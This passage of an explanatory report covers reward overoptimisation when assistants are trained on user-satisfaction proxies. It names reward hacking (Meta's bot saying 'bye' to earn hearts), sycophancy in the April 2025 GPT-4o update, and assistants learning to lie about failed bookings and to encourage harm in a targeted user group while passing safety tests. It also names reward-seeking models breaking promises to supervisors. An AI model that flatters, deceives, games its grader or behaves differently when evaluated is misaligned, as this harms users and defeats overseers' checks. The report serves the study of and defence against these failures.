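Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, propose a method called PACE that forecasts the gain in human ratings before any optimisation:

human gain ≈ A√d + Bd

This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' first formula, but the coefficients come from human ratings. PACE assumes that optimisation multiplies the probability of each output by e^(t × score) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. No other change raises the average score as much for the same d.

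Let z be an output's score in standard deviations above or below the mean, and j its human rating minus the average rating. Then

A = √2 × average(z × j)

B = average(z² × j) − ⅔ × average(z × j) × average(z³)

A is √2 times the correlation between scores and ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings, and it describes how quickly ratings improve at the start. B describes how the curve bends. Since z² is large for both very high and very low scores, B is negative when outputs with extreme scores have below-average ratings overall. The last term corrects for a skewed distribution of scores.

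Suppose the maker's conversations fall into three groups:

| State model's score | Share of conversations | z | Users' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.5% | −2 | 2.00 |
| Average | 75% | 0 | 3.67 |
| High | 12.5% | 2 | 4.00 |

The overall average is 3.5, so j is −1.5 for the low group and 0.5 for the high group. This gives A = √2 × (0.375 + 0.125) = 0.707 and B = −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5. Users clearly dislike the low-scoring conversations but only slightly prefer the high-scoring ones to average ones, so the gain soon slows.

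At d = 0.01 the forecast is 0.071 − 0.005 = 0.066 points. At d = 0.10 it is 0.224 − 0.050 = 0.174 points, so ten times the divergence produces only 2.6 times the gain. An exact recalculation of the average for d = 0.10 gives 0.179, with the high-scoring group having grown from 12.5% to 27% of conversations.

PACE needs at least two human ratings for each output in the calibration sample. If one person's rating is the proxy, the target comes from the other people's ratings, so that the proxy and the target don't share the same noise. If the proxy is an LLM judge, the target is the average of the human ratings. Extra ratings make this average less noisy, which matters a lot for B. In one dataset, a second expert rating cut the average error in B from 0.062 to 0.043.

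Choi and colleagues estimated A and B on 30% of the items in each dataset and forecast the gain on the other 70%. The table shows the average error at d = 0.10, in each dataset's own rating units.

| Items and proxy | Actual gain | Error of PACE | Error using A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one human rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations, one human rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
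| Stories, one human rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The forecasts were good, but simply fitting a curve to the calibration items worked equally well. PACE's main advantage is that its coefficients explain why a gain is large or small. But these tests only gave more weight to existing texts with high scores. They didn't involve training a model or writing new texts, and the ratings measured the quality of texts rather than a user's state.

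The one test that involved training was less encouraging. Choi and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on 968 pairs of answers chosen by one reward model, and measured the gain with another. At an average d of 0.04, the gain was 0.021, about half the 0.042 that ideal reweighting would have achieved. The PACE forecast was off by 0.017 on average, hardly better than the 0.021 error from forecasting no gain. The researchers calculated these gains by reweighting a fixed set of answers, and no people rated the trained model's output.

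PACE also does not cover strong optimisation. Choi and colleagues checked it mainly up to d = 0.10, and even picking the better of two answers usually exceeds that. In the maker's example, the formula would peak at d = 0.5, but Choi and colleagues warn against reading a negative B as a forecast of decline. The maker can use PACE to decide whether gentle optimisation is worth trying, but not to decide when to stop optimising.

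### Meta's training on predicted hearts

The best evidence from real users comes from Meta, where Han and colleagues trained a chatbot to earn more heart reactions. Users give these reactions by pressing and holding a message, and they do so for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to later use. If the share of a new user's first-day messages that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%. This doesn't show that more hearts would make people return, since people who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back. Han and colleagues don't report whether users of the trained versions came back more often.

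They built their classifier for hearts from a language model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on a million replies, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They oversampled replies with hearts so that these made up 10% of the set. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the classifier scored the first higher 85% of the time. Its average score for the original chatbot was 0.022, about 22 times the real rate of hearts. The oversampling probably explains much of this gap, so the scores are useful for comparing models but not as probabilities.

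To test the comparisons, Han and colleagues took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts. They compared each version's average score on 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95, and even with only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. The classifier therefore predicted the change in hearts well for versions that hadn't been trained to raise its score.

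They then used the classifier as a reward, together with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and gave them to randomly chosen users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted probability of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
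| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The hearts were actual reactions, and the classifier ranked the three versions correctly. The 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 9.7% rise is less certain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, but the calculation treats every message as independent, although the same user may have sent many of them. An interval that accounted for this would probably be wider and could include zero.

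Helpfulness, as measured by the reward model for helpfulness, fell by about 5% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, even though it had the largest weight in the reward. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions.

Training mistakenly rewarded the model for saying goodbye. Users tend to give a heart as they leave, in response to a conversation that has gone well, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who had typed gibberish, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

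Han and colleagues found visible exploitation of the reward only in the aggressive version. But the moderate version accounts for more than half of the increase in "bye", so the problem probably began before anyone reading individual conversations would have noticed it.

The farewells can't explain most of the extra hearts, however. If replies with "bye" still received hearts at twice the usual rate, the additional farewells would account for about 2 of the 28 percentage points. The replies also became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users may have preferred the new tone. But the classifier was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so a false answer in that tone could also have received a high score.

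### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because the updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A new reply has no rating yet, so the reward presumably came from a model trained on earlier ratings, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

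Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly wrong, and some worried about its tone. But OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response. The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

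The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, direct preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model to earn good thumbs ratings, so a good result could show that the training had worked without showing that it had helped anyone. Testing a different group of users might not have made the check more reliable. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that the preference for flattering answers held across scenarios and kinds of participant.

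OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results are good. It also planned an early trial for users willing to give detailed feedback.

OpenAI's account shows that it added the thumbs reward, that its checks missed the problem, and that it overruled testers' doubts, but not how much the reward contributed. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. It calls this an early assessment and reports no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs reward.

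Sycophancy can also arise without user feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

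One of the three measures counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such rates mix up how strongly an objection moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer. None of this rules out OpenAI's explanation, because a model can be sycophantic before preference training and become more so when a developer adds a reward for users' approval. Yang and colleagues did not test the effect of adding such a reward.

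### When training changes the person

In the cases so far, training exploits mistakes in the proxy. A perfect state model would remove those mistakes, but another danger would remain, because an assistant can also get a better reaction by changing the person who gives it.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) produced this effect by repeatedly training an assistant on the most positive and most negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user was unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The simulation assumed that users who did it had a pleasant experience and rated later replies higher. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and many more users took the harmful action. The later ratings matched how these users felt, but the assistant had helped cause that feeling.

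In another setting, the assistant learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed and the user couldn't see the error. This is the same problem as in the earlier example of the tenant and the landlord's letter, except that training now searches for errors the user won't notice.

The most worrying result came from therapy-like conversations in which the researchers made only 2% of users likely to reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. The assistant learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

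Williams and colleagues built the simulated users' weaknesses into the experiment, so it can't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. It does show that training can find a weakness in a small group of users. The same could happen when an assistant learns from ratings that simulated users generate as part of their hidden states.

### When a model learns what its grader wants

Training may also teach a model to seek high scores from whatever evaluates it, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that does what its developer wants, as long as what the developer wants also scores highest.

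*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that follows its developer. The researchers further trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents stated that the grader (the program that scores the model's work) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents stated the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The first copy should keep the promise more often if the model follows its developer, and the second should keep it more often if the model seeks reward.

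The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, which aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also tended to grow on tests of coding style, though not on every task. In a separate open model trained on cheating at tests, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model.

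These versions differ from the o3 that the public used, and their grader wasn't a model of human satisfaction, so it is an open question whether training on predicted satisfaction has the same effect. If it does, an assistant might behave well in conversations that look like an evaluation and differently in others. Its maker would then need to test it in ordinary use, with no sign that the replies are being scored.

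### How well safeguards work

The most common safeguard is to limit d by subtracting a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early, and the result at any given d was no better than without it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found that a penalty didn't prevent overoptimisation, and that larger judges mostly delayed it. Meta used a penalty too, and its model still produced the farewells. Stopping early helps only if the developer has another measure that shows when to stop.

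A limit on average d also does little to protect small groups. Suppose an assistant's rate of harmful advice rises from 1% to 99%, but only for 2% of its users. The divergence for those users is about 4.5. If nothing changes for anyone else, the average is 0.02 × 4.5 = 0.09, which is within the range PACE treats as gentle. The maker should therefore check d separately for groups it has chosen in advance, and look at the conversations that changed most.

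Another safeguard is to combine several rewards. Meta's results show that a weighted sum lets a gain in hearts offset a loss of helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would stop an unhelpful goodbye from earning credit, but they haven't tested it.

Some evidence supports penalizing specific faults during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares two training runs for a counselling model, one with a reward model alone and one that added penalties for faults discovered during training. The counselling score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 with the reward model alone, and peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80 with penalties. Scores from two other judges followed the same pattern, but all three judges were language models, and each method was run only once.

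Filtering training data can push a model towards faults that are harder to see. When Williams and colleagues had an LLM judge remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety data, even at up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

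Keeping one evaluation proxy out of training is sensible, but Liu, Yu and colleagues show why a second LLM judge may not be enough. They trained small judges to imitate a large one, then trained language models to score highly with the small judges. Some of these language models learned to write misleading replies that didn't do what the user asked. Both the large judge and GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training, gave these replies high scores. On a creative-writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 judged, one small model beat its comparison model about 90% of the time.

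A judge's agreement with trusted labels didn't predict how it would perform as a reward. Two judges agreed with a large judge at 0.88 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Training against the first produced outputs that the large judge scored poorly, while training against the second produced outputs that the large judge wrongly scored highly. A held-out measure should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as whether the assistant completed the task. Such evidence is also needed because people often rate failed conversations as satisfying.

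New human ratings of the trained model's replies are the most direct check, because they cover the kind of reply that training has made common. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of collecting preferences between the latest model's answers, training a new reward model on them and optimising against it. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, and reward models trained on the data from all rounds did much better than those trained only on the latest. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The preferences again came from a reward model, and the language model was very small, with 410 million parameters.

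The maker can do the same on a small scale by treating each round of training as a new candidate version and collecting 200 ratings of it, as before. If the state model's average score rises by 0.5 points in one round but users' ratings rise by only 0.2, the maker should retrain the state model on ratings of the new version before continuing. If users' ratings stop rising while the state model's scores continue to rise, the maker should go back to the previous version.

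Ratings of this kind still miss errors that users don't notice and changes in the users themselves. To catch these, the maker needs experts to check a random sample of answers and a random group of users to stay on the untrained version for several months.
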